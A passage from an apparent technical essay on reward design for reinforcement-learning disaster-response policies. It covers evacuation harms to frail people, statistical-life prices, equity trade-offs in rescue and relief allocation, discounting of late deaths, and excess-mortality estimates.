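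The learned policy's exposure was 262 ± 26 person-hours over five training runs, against 308 for the tuned rule. Before seeing any results, the researchers had decided to count the policy as better only if its lead exceeded the statistical uncertainty in most runs, and it did so in none. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 172 fewer exposed person-hours to 34 more, and the two policies produced identical outcomes in 16 of the 18 windows. The tuned rule also had a slightly better combined total at a weight of 0.2 (8,652 against 8,663), so the learned policy's lower exposure did not clearly improve the quantity it was trained to improve.

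These figures are for perfect forecasts. In a second test, with forecast errors that grew from 2 to 6 centimetres over 12 hours and a limit of two sandbag deployments, a rule tuned for those conditions had an exposure of 645, and the learned policy had 673 ± 38. In a third test, switching off the part of the network that passes information between neighbouring zones, roads and shelters barely changed exposure, which was 285 ± 77.

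The island's geography accounts for much of this. Three zones contain nearly all the exposure, one of them 90% of it, and the simulator chooses where each action goes. The one good response to every storm is therefore to lay sandbags in time. The policy learned this from outcomes alone, without being told the water level at which to act, and Sano and colleagues emphasise this result. It does not test whether the policy can handle a real conflict between exposure and displacement, because laying sandbags in time involves little conflict between the two.

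### When evacuation kills

With a weight of 0.2, a needless evacuation counts as a nuisance, which may be fair for a healthy adult who spends a night in a sports hall. For frail people, the journey can be more dangerous than the hazard. The best evidence for this comes from the March 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan.

Care homes in the nearby city of Minamisoma were outside the compulsory evacuation zone, but moved all their residents out within about two weeks because supplies of food, petrol and medicine were failing and people feared radiation. Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues (2013), in *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, traced the 328 residents of five of these homes. Within a year, 75 had died. The death rate was 2.68 times that of the previous five years, which implies about 47 more deaths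 than usual.

The homes fared very differently. Three of them moved their residents about 300 kilometres without government support, to places that were not ready for them. Residents lay on thin mattresses on the floor, and medical supplies stopped for three days. Two other homes had government support and suitable vehicles. The death rate did not rise in one of these, a rehabilitation home with its own medical service, but it rose almost fourfold in the other, whose residents needed more intensive care. The distance travelled had no measurable effect on the risk of death, but the first move carried about twice the risk of later moves.

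All five homes in this study evacuated, so it cannot separate the harm of moving from the shock of the earthquake. Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher...*, added two homes in the city of Soma that had not evacuated. They also compared deaths within weeks of a move with cancers decades later by measuring both as total days of life expectancy lost across everyone affected.

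The 191 residents of three Minamisoma homes lost 11,000 person-days of life expectancy through the rapid evacuation, or about 58 days each. The Soma figures suggest that they would have lost 880 person-days to the disaster even without a move. Leaving at once instead of 90 days later prevented a loss of only 27 person-days from radiation among residents and staff combined. Even a dose of 100 millisieverts, the top of the international reference range for emergencies, would have taken 5,800 person-days from them. Murakami and colleagues do not blame the homes, since nobody knew at the time whether the reactors would get worse. They also could not estimate how many people would have died in a slower, better-prepared evacuation, so the full benefit of waiting is unknown.

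Hospital patients were in even greater danger. Matsumoto, Sawano and colleagues (2026) report in *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* that 43 patients from three hospitals died immediately after evacuation and 17 more died within three months. *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* attributes such deaths to interrupted medical care, with kidney failure and hypothermia among the causes.

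The evidence from American hurricanes is less uniform. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations Among Florida Nursing Home Residents After Hurricane Irma* describes earlier work on hurricanes Katrina, Rita, Gustav and Ike, which found that nursing-home residents who evacuated had a higher risk of death than those who sheltered in place. But deaths rose in both groups. According to testimony to the US Senate Special Committee on Aging, there were 277 extra deaths in total within 30 days among 36,389 exposed residents.

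*The Relationship Between Evacuation and Health Care Outcomes Among Assisted Living Residents* (Hua, Patel and colleagues, 2024) studied 25,130 people in assisted-living communities in Florida during Hurricane Irma in 2017. The 3,402 who evacuated made more visits to emergency departments and nursing homes in the following month than those who stayed, but mortality did not differ significantly between the two groups. Staying can also be dangerous. After the same hurricane cut the power to the air conditioning in a nursing home near Miami, 12 residents died, many of them from the heat.

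Given this evidence, a fixed penalty for each frail person moved, plus a small hourly penalty for everyone, would be better than simply raising 0.2. The Lido reward penalises every hour away from home, but the Fukushima deaths were most closely linked to the first move. It also applies the penalty only if the zone stays dry, even though a journey can kill a patient whether or not her home later floods. The change matters on the Lido because assisted evacuation, one of the policy's five actions, is for the people whom a move is most likely to harm.

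The right penalty for moving people also depends on preparation. In an invented example, suppose a hurried move kills one care-home resident in 20 and staying in a flooded home kills one in five. Moving everyone saves lives only if the chance of flooding is above 25%. If nurses, beds and medicines are waiting at the destination and the risk of the move falls to one in 100, the threshold drops to 5%. A reward with one fixed displacement weight cannot represent this difference, and it would not reward a policy for spending an early hour finding beds.

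Staying may not be possible either. Matsumoto and colleagues describe hospitals near Fukushima that were ordered to shelter but had to evacuate when staff and supplies ran out. Japan's criteria for choosing between sheltering and evacuation use radiation levels and don't account for such shortages. The symposium report suggests simulating the risks to patients based on staffing, building damage, outside support and the patients' condition. A learned policy would need much the same information in its state for any weight on displacement to make sense.

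### The value of a statistical life

Weights such as 0.2 are hard to criticise because there is nothing outside the model to compare them with. Government economists have faced a similar problem for decades when deciding whether a safer road or a flood wall is worth its cost. They usually solve it by expressing every harm in money, including the risk of death.

The *value of a statistical life* is the sum official analyses assign to preventing one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. The figure comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to reduce their chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million and could expect one fewer death among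 them, though nobody knows in advance whose. The figure is therefore not an estimate of what a particular person is worth, or of what that person would pay to escape certain death.

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses such prices to decide which protective projects should receive grants. Its *Standard Economic Value Methodology Report* (2023) values a death at $12.5 million in 2022 dollars and each injury at a fraction of that, from 0.3% for a minor one to 59.3% for a critical one. An hour lost to evacuation, cleaning up or insurance claims is valued at $40.23, the average hourly cost of employing a worker in private industry. FEMA has since issued a newer version of the report and does not endorse using these values outside its grant programmes, but they are still useful for showing what a set of prices implies.

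Dividing one figure by the other makes one death equal to about 311,000 lost hours. Evacuating all 15,763 residents of the Lido for 20 hours would take up about that much time, so, counting only time, it would have to prevent at least one expected death to be worthwhile. The US health department's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2025* (Kearsley, 2025) gives $13.6 million for a death and $19.75 for an hour of unpaid time, which makes a death equal to about 689,000 hours. At those prices, an evacuation that prevented one expected death could last about 44 hours and still be worthwhile. The two departments nearly agree on the price of a death, and most of the difference comes from the price of an hour.

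The same prices can be used to check the Lido weights. If a displaced hour costs $40.23, the weights imply that an exposed hour costs five times as much, or $201, and a sandbag deployment about $32,000. If death is the only harm that exposure causes, $201 corresponds to a one in 62,000 chance of dying for each hour in a flooded zone. American prices may not suit an Italian island, but a works department can compare the sandbag figure with what it roughly costs to send out a crew, and a flood specialist can say whether one in 62,000 is too high an estimate for people living upstairs.

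### Should a reward contain a price for a life?

The main argument for explicit prices is that a reward without them still involves the same trade-offs. If a reward has a term for crew cost and none for deaths, it sets the value of a life at zero. A commentary in Fortune (2026) accuses the US Environmental Protection Agency of doing this by leaving health benefits out of its cost-benefit analysis. Explicit prices also expose inconsistencies. If one part of an emergency plan spends $30 million for each death it prevents, while another excludes measures that would prevent a death for $1 million, moving money from the first to the second would save more people at the same cost.

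Adding everything up in money, however, allows many minor harms to outweigh a death. At FEMA's rates, 334 minor injuries, such as sprained fingers and first-degree burns, are enough. A person who accepts each price separately may still reject a policy that lets somebody drown in order to prevent a few hundred sprains. A commuter who drives to work to save half an hour also trades a risk of death for a small benefit, as an economist might point out, but she accepts a tiny risk on her own behalf. A dispatch policy may have to choose between a known person on a roof and small benefits to many others. Prices derived from risks of one in 100,000 are a poor guide to the value of rescuing a person who has an even chance of dying.

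Official prices also change for reasons unrelated to disasters. FEMA's figure rose from $7.5 million in 2020 to $11.6 million in September 2021, mostly because the agency changed its method. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026), the US regulator of household goods, withdrew its 2024 guidance on the subject. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, that guidance had valued children's lives at twice the adult rate. When a price changes, an analyst can update one cell of a spreadsheet, but somebody has to notice the change and retrain a learned policy, because the old price is built into thousands of network weights.

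Willingness to pay also depends on income. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, conclude that analysts must add a separate account of who gains and who pays. Similarly, a reward that counts damage in money favours districts with expensive property. Some considerations may have no sensible price. A US Department of Homeland Security memo (DHS, 2024) allows for important values that analysts leave unquantified, including human dignity and fairness.

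Planners who don't want to set a price can use a fixed limit instead. Venice, for example, has a mandatory evacuation at 150 centimetres, which the simulator carries out whatever the reward. Such a rule is easy to explain and audit, but choosing the threshold, such as 150 centimetres rather than 140, still means balancing disruption against danger.

Prices seem easiest to defend for crew time, equipment and inconvenience, where a mistake costs money. They are hardest to defend when they would lead the policy to leave an identifiable person in mortal danger. In that case, restricting which actions the policy can take is probably safer, even though it makes the reward less complete.

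### Four sets of weights for one forest

People who disagree about weights may still agree about what to do, and a simulator can help them find out. McGregor, Houtman and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Optimization of Wildfire Suppression Policies with SMAC*, tried this approach for part of the Deschutes National Forest in Oregon. Disputes between timber companies, environmentalists and residents of the Pacific Northwest had sometimes turned violent in the 1990s. The researchers hoped each group could enter its own weights, see the resulting policy and negotiate from there.

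Each time lightning starts a fire in their model, the policy chooses between fighting it and letting it burn. The simulation covers 100 years. The reward has five components:

- the cost of fighting fires, which grows with their size and duration
- the value of the timber harvest
- the forest's distance from an official target for its vegetation
- the number of smoky days
- the forest's distance from the open stands of old pine that hikers and campers prefer

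The policy is a small decision tree that a forest manager can read. Its branches depend on whether rain or snow will soon put the fire out, how much fuel has built up, how dry the conditions are and how close the date is to the start or end of the fire season. A program searches for the 14 thresholds that give the highest return. Simulating one century in the full simulator can take seven hours, so the search uses a fast approximation built from stored runs.

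When the reward has only one component, the best policy tends to be trivial, either to suppress every fire or to let every fire burn. No optimisation method can find a subtle policy if the reward contains no conflicting goals. When the reward has several components, the best policy still has a strong default but departs from it for fires exceptional enough to justify doing so.

McGregor and colleagues then combined the components into rewards for four constituencies. The "timber" reward counts the harvest and the cost of fighting fires. The "politics" reward represents a decision-maker who does not pay for firefighting. The "home owner" reward counts smoke and recreation, and the "composite" reward sums all five components without weights. Even in an unweighted sum, the units determine how much of one component offsets a given amount of another. Recording costs in thousands of dollars instead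 of dollars would make them count a thousand times less.

The best policies for timber and politics both let most fires burn, the timber policy to benefit later harvests and the politics policy to meet the vegetation target. The composite policy was very similar. The home-owner policy suppressed about 80% of fires because its reward penalises smoke, and let the rest burn because occasional fires keep the woods open for walkers. The timber, politics and composite rewards therefore led to much the same behaviour despite their different weights, so those groups could negotiate a policy without agreeing on the weights.

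This agreement is less certain than it looks. The researchers ran each policy at least 50 times in the full simulator, and the optimised policy was clearly better than the alternatives only for the home-owner reward. For the other three rewards, results varied too much by chance between simulated centuries to show which policy was best. The fast approximation also overestimated the return every time, which is expected when a program searches for the highest of many noisy estimates.

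None of the five reward components counts deaths or burnt houses. The home owners' reward is based on smoke and hiking, so it includes no penalty for the loss of their homes. McGregor and colleagues expected their tool to help people discover what a reward leaves out, and a real home owner would probably point out this omission quickly.

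## Who is protected when the reward is a total

A weighted sum weighs one kind of harm against another, such as an hour in danger against an hour away from home, but does not account for how the harm is spread between people. Ten rescues in one street add as much to the return as ten rescues in ten villages, so training steers the policy towards whichever next rescue is quickest.

### One boat and two districts

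In a hypothetical flood, 48 people are waiting in Quayside and 16 in Upland. The town has one boat with four seats, and twelve hours of daylight remain. A round trip to Quayside takes one hour and a round trip to Upland takes three, so each trip to Upland takes as long as three to Quayside.

| Trips to Upland | Rescued from Quayside | Rescued from Upland | Total | Chance of rescue in Quayside | Chance of rescue in Upland |
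|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 0 | 48 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 36 | 4 | 40 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 24 | 8 | 32 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 0% | 100% |

If the reward is the number of people rescued, the best policy never sends rescuers to Upland. Similarly, green-first loading in the Arctic evacuation leaves the stretcher cases on the shore because each of them takes up three places.

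A serious defence of this result is that someone equally likely to be any of the 64 people has a 75% chance of rescue if the boat doesn't go to Upland, and only 50% if it makes two trips there. But this assumes that nobody knows where they will be. Upland is three hours away in every flood, so its residents know in advance that the policy will never help them.

Giving Upland a higher weight can switch all the trips from Quayside to Upland, but it can't make a split between them the single best plan, because each trip moved changes the total by the same amount. If each person rescued in Upland counts w times, a trip there earns 4w and gives up 12. With w below 3, the best policy still makes no trips to Upland. With w above 3, it makes all four there and none to Quayside. At exactly 3, every plan in the table scores 48.

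### Houses or households

Counting damage in money also biases the reward towards expensive property. The official value of a statistical life is normally the same for rich and poor people, but rich people's houses are usually worth more. Suppose a crew can sandbag only one of two streets, and a flood would destroy a fifth of the value of the homes on the other. Hill Road has 10 houses worth $900,000 each, and Canal Row has 60 flats worth $100,000 each. Protecting Hill Road prevents $1.8 million of damage and protecting Canal Row prevents $1.2 million, so a system rewarded for avoiding damage would send the crew to Hill Road and leave the 60 households on Canal Row unprotected.

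GFDRR's *Unbreakable* (2016), a policy note from the disaster-risk facility that the World Bank manages, describes the same bias in public investment, where projects chosen for the damage they avoid tend to protect richer areas. It contrasts *asset losses*, the value of the buildings, equipment and crops destroyed, with *well-being losses*, which also reflect how badly each loss affects the person who bears it. Economists often model well-being as the logarithm of a person's yearly consumption. A $5,000 drop in consumption then reduces well-being by ln(10/5), or 0.69 units, for someone who lives on $10,000 a year, and by ln(100/95), or 0.05 units, for someone who lives on $100,000.

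In the 117 countries the World Bank studied, asset losses average $327 billion a year, and well-being losses are equivalent to $520 billion of lost consumption. People in the poorest fifth lose half as much in assets as the average person but more than twice as much well-being. The choice of project also depends on which loss is measured. The table compares two ways of cutting the share of people exposed to natural hazards by 5%.

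| Who gets the protection | Asset losses avoided per year | Well-being gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| Only the poorest 20% | $7 billion | $40 billion |
| Only the other 80% | $19 billion | $22 billion |

Judged by assets, protecting the better-off majority is almost three times as good. Judged by well-being, protecting the poorest is nearly twice as good.

*Global Socio-economic Resilience to Natural Disasters* (Middelanis, Jafino and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 132 countries, using simulated households. On average, each dollar of asset losses reduced well-being by the same amount as a $2 drop in national consumption spread evenly across the population. Measures for people on low incomes usually prevented more well-being loss per dollar spent.

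A designer can move a reward some way in this direction by dividing each household's damage by its income. If households earn $200,000 a year on Hill Road and $30,000 on Canal Row, the flood damage would total nine years of household income on Hill Road and forty on Canal Row, so the sandbags would go to Canal Row. This method needs income data for every street, which a fire or flood service may not have. It also cannot make up for actions the policy lacks. Insurance and cash payments after a disaster reduce well-being losses without preventing physical damage, so a reward based on damage would give them no credit.

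### The rising cost of going without

Relief logistics has its own answer to the remote village. Food and water must keep arriving, so the harm depends on how long each place has waited. Holguín-Veras, Pérez and colleagues (2013), in *On the Appropriate Objective Function for Post-Disaster Humanitarian Logistics Models*, argue for minimising the sum of transport costs and *deprivation costs*. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras (2016), in *Inventory-Allocation Distribution Models for Postdisaster Humanitarian Logistics*, define deprivation cost as the economic value of the suffering that comes from lacking a good or service. In simplified form, their objective is

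social cost = transport cost + Σ (people in a place) × g(time since its last supply)

The model applies the second term as a penalty whenever a delivery ends a shortage, and at the end for everyone still waiting. The function g rises increasingly steeply, so the third day without water adds more to the penalty than the first.

The increasing steepness of g protects distant places. Suppose one truck can supply one of two equally large villages each day for four days. If g is a straight line, g(t) = t, the gaps between deliveries add up to four days in each village whatever the truck does. Every schedule scores 8 for each pair of villagers, one from each village, so if the farther village is even slightly more expensive to reach, the truck goes to the nearer one every day. If g(t) = t², that schedule scores 4 × 1² in the near village and 4² in the far one, or 20 in total. Alternating between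 the villages lowers the score to 14.

Holguín-Veras, Amaya-Leal and colleagues estimated the curve for drinking water in *Econometric estimation of deprivation cost functions*. They used contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay in a described situation, and found that the cost was not proportional to the time spent without water. What people would pay depends on how much money they have, so separate curves for rich and poor districts could bring back the bias towards wealth. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras use a single curve for everyone, arguing that relief teams seldom have detailed information about individuals after a disaster. This treats rich and poor people the same, but it also treats a baby the same as a healthy adult.

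Deprivation cost can show differences that a count of deliveries misses. In *The Stochastic Dynamic Post-Disaster Inventory Allocation Problem with Trucks and UAVs*, adding drones to a fleet of trucks left the share of demand covered about the same, but cut deprivation costs by 18–22% and the longest time any place went without supplies by 19–40%. A policy rewarded only for coverage would have earned little extra reward by using the drones.

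Even when the total is a sum of deprivation costs, a small group can bear a large part of it. *CoRe-MARL* (Chowdhury, Prapti and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gutjahr and Fischer, who showed that minimising this total does not deal adequately with inequality. Gutjahr and Fischer proposed correcting for this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when everybody bears the same cost.

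### From the sum to the worst-off

A *social welfare function* turns the outcomes of many people into one number and can give more weight to those who do badly. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, use a family of such functions called generalised p-means. For outcomes x₁ to x_N, all positive, the score is

M_p = ((x₁^p + … + x_N^p) / N)^(1/p)

At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average, which ranks policies in the same order as the sum. As p falls, low outcomes count for more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the Nth root of the product of the outcomes, and at p = −∞ it becomes the worst-off person's outcome.

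In the boat example, if each person's outcome is their chance of rescue, the best plan ignores Upland when p is above about 0.57. When p is between 0.57 and −1, the best plan makes one trip there and saves eight fewer people in total than the plan that maximises the sum. When p is below −1, it makes two trips and saves sixteen fewer. Hardly anyone has a view on whether p should be −0.5 or −1.5, but choosing −1.5 means saving eight fewer people.

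The answer also depends on what the formula averages over. If it averages over the two districts instead of the 64 people, every plan in the table scores exactly 50% at p = 1.

Designers can also choose whether to apply the formula to each flood or to the average over many floods. Suppose a policy sends the boat to Upland for the whole day in one flood out of four, chosen at random, and otherwise only to Quayside. Over the years, people in Upland have a 25% chance of rescue and the average total is 40, the same as with one trip in every flood. But in each flood, nobody is rescued from one of the two districts. Kim and colleagues note that scoring each run separately suits decisions where a single run matters most, while scoring the averages suits decisions that recur. A flood that comes once in a generation looks more like a single run, although they score averages in their own disaster experiment.

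### What equity cost in simulated relief

Chowdhury and colleagues trained six relief centres to share perishable supplies, using a version of PPO in which every centre acts on its own information but all receive the same reward:

reward = 2 × (service at the worst-served centre) − 3 × (service gap) − 4 × max(0, 0.60 − network service)

Service is the share of demand that a centre meets, and the gap is how far the six centres' service levels are, on average, from their mean. The policy was then run, without retraining, in a simulation of six Florida counties after Hurricane Ian in 2022.

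| Policy | Share of all demand met | Service at worst-served centre | Service gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.726 | 0.276 | 0.245 |
| Equal shares of any surplus to all other centres | 0.749 | 0.419 | 0.177 |
| Learned policy | 0.686 | 0.454 | 0.126 |

Sharing surpluses equally needs no training, and it improved both the total demand met and the result for the worst-served centre compared with no sharing. The learned policy raised the worst-served centre by another 3.5 percentage points but met 6.3 points less of total demand, leaving the total lower than with no sharing. Charlotte, the hardest-hit county, rose from 0.348 without sharing to 0.551, while Lee, which had supplies to spare, fell from 0.918 to 0.766.

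The gap term may be part of the reason. Suppose two centres with equal demand meet 90% and 50% of it. The gap is 0.2 and the reward is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the better centre lets food spoil until it meets only 70%, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the reward rises to 0.7, although nobody is better off. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The reward's third term guards against this only once total service drops below 60%. It is unclear how much of the loss in Florida came from levelling down, because transfers also took one to four days and lost part of their load on the way.

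Chowdhury and colleagues also inferred demand and supply in the case study from power cuts, applications for federal aid and the records of a food bank network, rather than from actual relief deliveries. On their synthetic test disruptions, the learned policy's lead over equal sharing at the worst-served centre (0.356 against 0.342) was not statistically significant.

Equity can also slow an evacuation. *Strategizing Equitable Transit Evacuations* (Tang, Wang and Delle Monache, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to plan bus evacuations on large city networks and builds equity into the strategy. A bus that detours to an outlying stop delays everyone already on board. The delay does little harm if every bus leaves well ahead of the danger. If the last buses leave as the fire arrives, the same delay could kill people, but a reward that only adds up travel minutes counts both delays the same.

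### Floors and priorities

Instead of building fairness into the score, a designer can keep the total as the reward and add a limit that the policy has to respect. A *constrained MDP* does this:

maximise the expected return, subject to expected service in district i ≥ dᵢ for every district

A common training method penalises falling short of each floor, with a weight λ on the penalty. The program raises λ while the policy misses the floor and lowers it when the policy clears the floor with room to spare. The designer chooses the floor, and training finds the corresponding weight. With a floor of 25% for Upland, the best plan makes one trip and rescues 40 people in total, eight fewer than without the floor. λ settles at the value where one rescue in Upland counts as much as three in Quayside.

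The standard formulation constrains only the average across floods, so the policy that serves only Upland in one flood out of four also meets the constraint. A town that wants help to reach Upland in every flood has to apply the constraint to each flood separately.

Floors work best when there is nearly enough for everyone. *Efficient and Equitable Bus-Based Hurricane Evacuation Planning* (2026), a conventional optimisation study of Charleston County, South Carolina, requires fair coverage of every region. Within 72 hours, its plan still evacuates 99.6% of the residents who depend on public transport, although the study too finds a trade-off between efficiency and regional balance. With one boat, however, no plan can give both Quayside and Upland a 60% chance of rescue. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras regard limits that no plan can meet as the main weakness of hard equity constraints in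 relief work. Because supplies are short by definition, modellers relax the limits until the program finds some solution, and the result becomes arbitrary. A fixed penalty can replace the limit, but if the penalty is low, the best-scoring plan accepts it and skips the distant places.

*Lexicographic ordering* instead ranks the objectives by importance. The program finds all the policies that do best on the first objective, then uses the next objective only to choose among those. If the chance of rescue in the worse-off district comes first and the total second, the boat makes two trips to Upland and rescues 32 people. If the total comes first, it makes no trips there, and the worse-off district's chance of rescue never affects the decision.

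Exact ties are rare in a realistic simulator, so the second objective would almost never affect the choice. Designers therefore allow some slack in the first. If the town puts the total first but accepts up to eight fewer rescues, the boat makes one trip to Upland. The ordering was meant to spare designers from deciding how many rescues to give up for fairness, but they have to decide that when they set the slack.

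### A short list to choose from

With floors, slack and p, people have to choose an abstract number before they see what it does. Kim and colleagues propose showing them a few finished policies instead. Their program builds a *portfolio*, a small set that contains a nearly best policy for every p from −∞ to 1. It starts with a very low p, which favours the worst-off, and finds the best policy there. It then searches for the highest p at which this policy still reaches, say, 90% of the best possible score, finds the best policy for that new p, and continues until it reaches p = 1. In the boat example, the plan with two trips to Upland achieves at least 67% of the best score at every p. If the portfolio holds the plans with no, one and two trips, one of them achieves 100% at every p.

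Kim and colleagues ran one of their tests on a synthetic disaster with 12 clusters of neighbourhoods, which differ in income, population density and distance from critical infrastructure. An aid agency hands out at most 150 units of aid per step, in blocks of 50. If a cluster gets less than it needs, there is a 30% chance that its need grows. The researchers generated 10,000 priority rules from six principles, such as lowest income first or greatest need per head first, and mixtures of them. The program selected policies from these rules instead of learning them through reinforcement learning.

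| Policies in the portfolio | Share of the best score guaranteed at every p | Same number of rules picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 53% |
| 2 | 90% | 57% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 61% |

Four policies were therefore almost as good as 10,000, whichever p a council might choose. A quicker search reached 92% with two policies. This is encouraging for negotiation, because people can compare who gets what under four plans, much as the Deschutes groups were meant to compare fire policies. But the result does not show that a portfolio of learned disaster policies would be as small or as reliable. When the same program used trained policies in a simple taxi game, a list of eight guaranteed less than a list of three (87% against 97%), which Kim and colleagues attribute to chance in training.

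The way clusters are scored also settles much of the choice before anybody sees the list. Half of each cluster's score is the share of its need that the agency meets, and each cluster counts once, whatever its size. One cluster has 36 people with high incomes who need 50 units, and another has 1,405 people with low incomes who need 1,000. A block of 50 units would meet all of the first cluster's need but only 5% of the second's, so at p = 1 it adds twenty times as much to this part of the total if it goes to the first. If clusters were weighted by population, it would add more by going to the second. Changing p cannot correct this in general, because p only affects how the scores are combined.

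Using a plain sum still means choosing p = 1 and a floor of zero, so it does not avoid the problem. Handing the list to the public does not settle it either. If the town votes between the boat plans and everyone votes for their own rescue, Quayside wins with 48 of the 64 votes and Upland gets no boat.

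## Late outcomes, long horizons and intermediate rewards

When a boat crew brings a woman to dry ground, the policy receives a reward within the hour. If she then misses her dialysis for a week and dies in a shelter, the policy's return doesn't change, because the simulated episode has already ended. In the Lido simulation, for example, each episode covers 24 hours. Designers can make episodes longer, but a late death may still barely affect the return, depending on the discount factor.

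### How fast a late death stops counting

With one decision an hour, 30 days contain 720 steps, so a death on day 30 has a weight of γ^720.

| γ per hour | Effective horizon | Weight of a death after 30 days | Deaths on day 30 that equal one death now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 hours | 0.0007 | About 1,390 |
| 0.995 | 200 hours | 0.03 | 37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 hours | 0.49 | 2 |

The *effective horizon* is the sum of the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). It indicates roughly how far ahead a policy considers consequences. With hourly time steps and γ = 0.99, a policy that maximised the return would accept a thousand deaths next month to prevent one in the current hour. Few people would defend that trade-off morally, but a designer may keep γ at 0.99 because it is a common setting in reinforcement learning software and training runs smoothly.

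The effect of the discount factor γ depends on the length of a time step. With one decision a day, γ = 0.99 gives a death on day 30 a weight of 0.74. Discounting future benefits at 3% a year, as an economist might, is equivalent to using an hourly γ of about 0.9999966.

Rempel and Shiell used no discounting in their Arctic model, which removes this problem but still leaves out anything that happens after the episode ends. A designer can partly account for later outcomes by adding a final reward based on an estimate of them, such as each patient's chance of surviving another month given their condition at dusk. That estimate has to come from medical data, because the simulation ends too early to test it.

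### The cost of looking further ahead

A longer horizon makes the return noisier. Suppose each hour's reward includes random variation that no decision could have influenced, and that this variation is independent from hour to hour and has the same variance every hour. The variance of the return is then proportional to 1/(1 − γ²). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the variance about tenfold, so the program needs about ten times as many episodes to estimate the return equally well.

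Late outcomes also make it harder to tell which decision caused a result, a difficulty known as *credit assignment*. If a patient dies on day 30 of an undiscounted episode, the return falls by the same amount for all 720 decisions before it, even if only the choice of shelter in hour six mattered. Training can find that choice only by averaging over many episodes in which the other 719 decisions varied too. A replayable simulator such as Moghaddasi's can test a suspect decision directly, but each test requires rerunning the rest of the episode.

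Most algorithms, including PPO, greatly reduce the noise by giving most weight to the rewards of the next few steps and relying increasingly on the value network's predictions for later rewards. But if the network predicts late deaths badly, its errors affect every update.

### Deaths that official counts miss

Both difficulties arise only if the simulator includes late deaths. Designers who want realistic death rates have to take them from records of past disasters, and there are two ways to count these deaths. An *attributed* death is one that a doctor or coroner has linked to the disaster, usually on the death certificate. *Excess deaths* are the number of deaths from all causes minus the number expected without the disaster. This is a statistical estimate for a population, so it doesn't identify which people died because of the disaster.

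Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, and the first official toll was 64. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* calls this a gross underestimate and explains that the island had not adopted the US protocol for certifying direct and indirect disaster deaths. Researchers at George Washington University instead estimated 2,975 excess deaths between September 2017 and February 2018 (GW Today, *GW Researchers*, 2018). The governor made this the official toll (Axios, *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study*, 2018).

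The summary of the university's report, which Latino Rebels republished, gives a 95% interval of 2,658 to 3,290. The estimate allows for people leaving the island, whose population fell from 3.33 million to 3.05 million in five months. A smaller population has fewer expected deaths, so ignoring the departures would have understated the excess. *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* mentions a Harvard survey that put the toll at perhaps 4,645, while a later review of the estimates arrived at 3,000 to 3,500. All these estimates are more than forty times the first count.

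Many of these people probably died because services failed. According to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*, only 9 of the island's 68 hospitals had power again after a month, and dialysis centres appear to have lacked generator fuel, clean water and working telephones. A death certificate that lists only kidney failure in such a case is accurate but does not record the hurricane's role.

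Some of the effect may last far longer than six months. Young and Hsiang (2024), in *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States*, reconstructed the winds of all 501 tropical cyclones that hit the contiguous United States from 1930 to 2015 and compared them with monthly death rates in each state from 1950. Storms arrive more or less at random, so a state's death rate after a storm can be compared with its rate before. The next storm often comes before the last one's effect has faded, so the model separates the overlapping effects. It also allows for seasons, temperature, national shocks and each state's own trends.

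Death rates stayed higher for 172 months after a storm, and the increase peaked after nearly six years. The average storm led to between 7,170 and 11,430 excess deaths, depending on the model, compared with 24 in government statistics. About 0.6% of these deaths occurred in the month of landfall, and about 6% occurred in the first year, based on the researchers' fitted curve. An episode that ended a year after the storm would miss nearly all of the deaths.

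Young and Hsiang write that they first thought the result was a calculation error. They reshuffled the storms across dates and states in four different ways, and the effect disappeared each time, which makes a statistical artefact less likely. They did not establish how the storms cause the deaths, but they suggest that savings spent on repairs instead of healthcare, relatives moving away, cuts in public budgets and long-term stress may contribute, among other things. Almost all the excess infant deaths (99%) came more than 21 months after the storm, so these children had not been conceived at landfall. If the estimates are right, preventing most of the deaths depends on housing, insurance and clinics, and a dispatch policy can prevent only a small share.

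Counting deaths over a shorter period gives much smaller numbers. *Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States* counts only the month of the storm and the month after. Hurricane Katrina was the deadliest of the 179 storms it studied, with 1,491 excess deaths (95% interval 563 to 3,206). That is a fifth or less of what Young and Hsiang estimate for an average storm, and lower than the 1,833 deaths that Axios gives for Katrina. Excess deaths are a net estimate that depends on a baseline and has a margin of error, so the figure can be lower than a count of individual victims.

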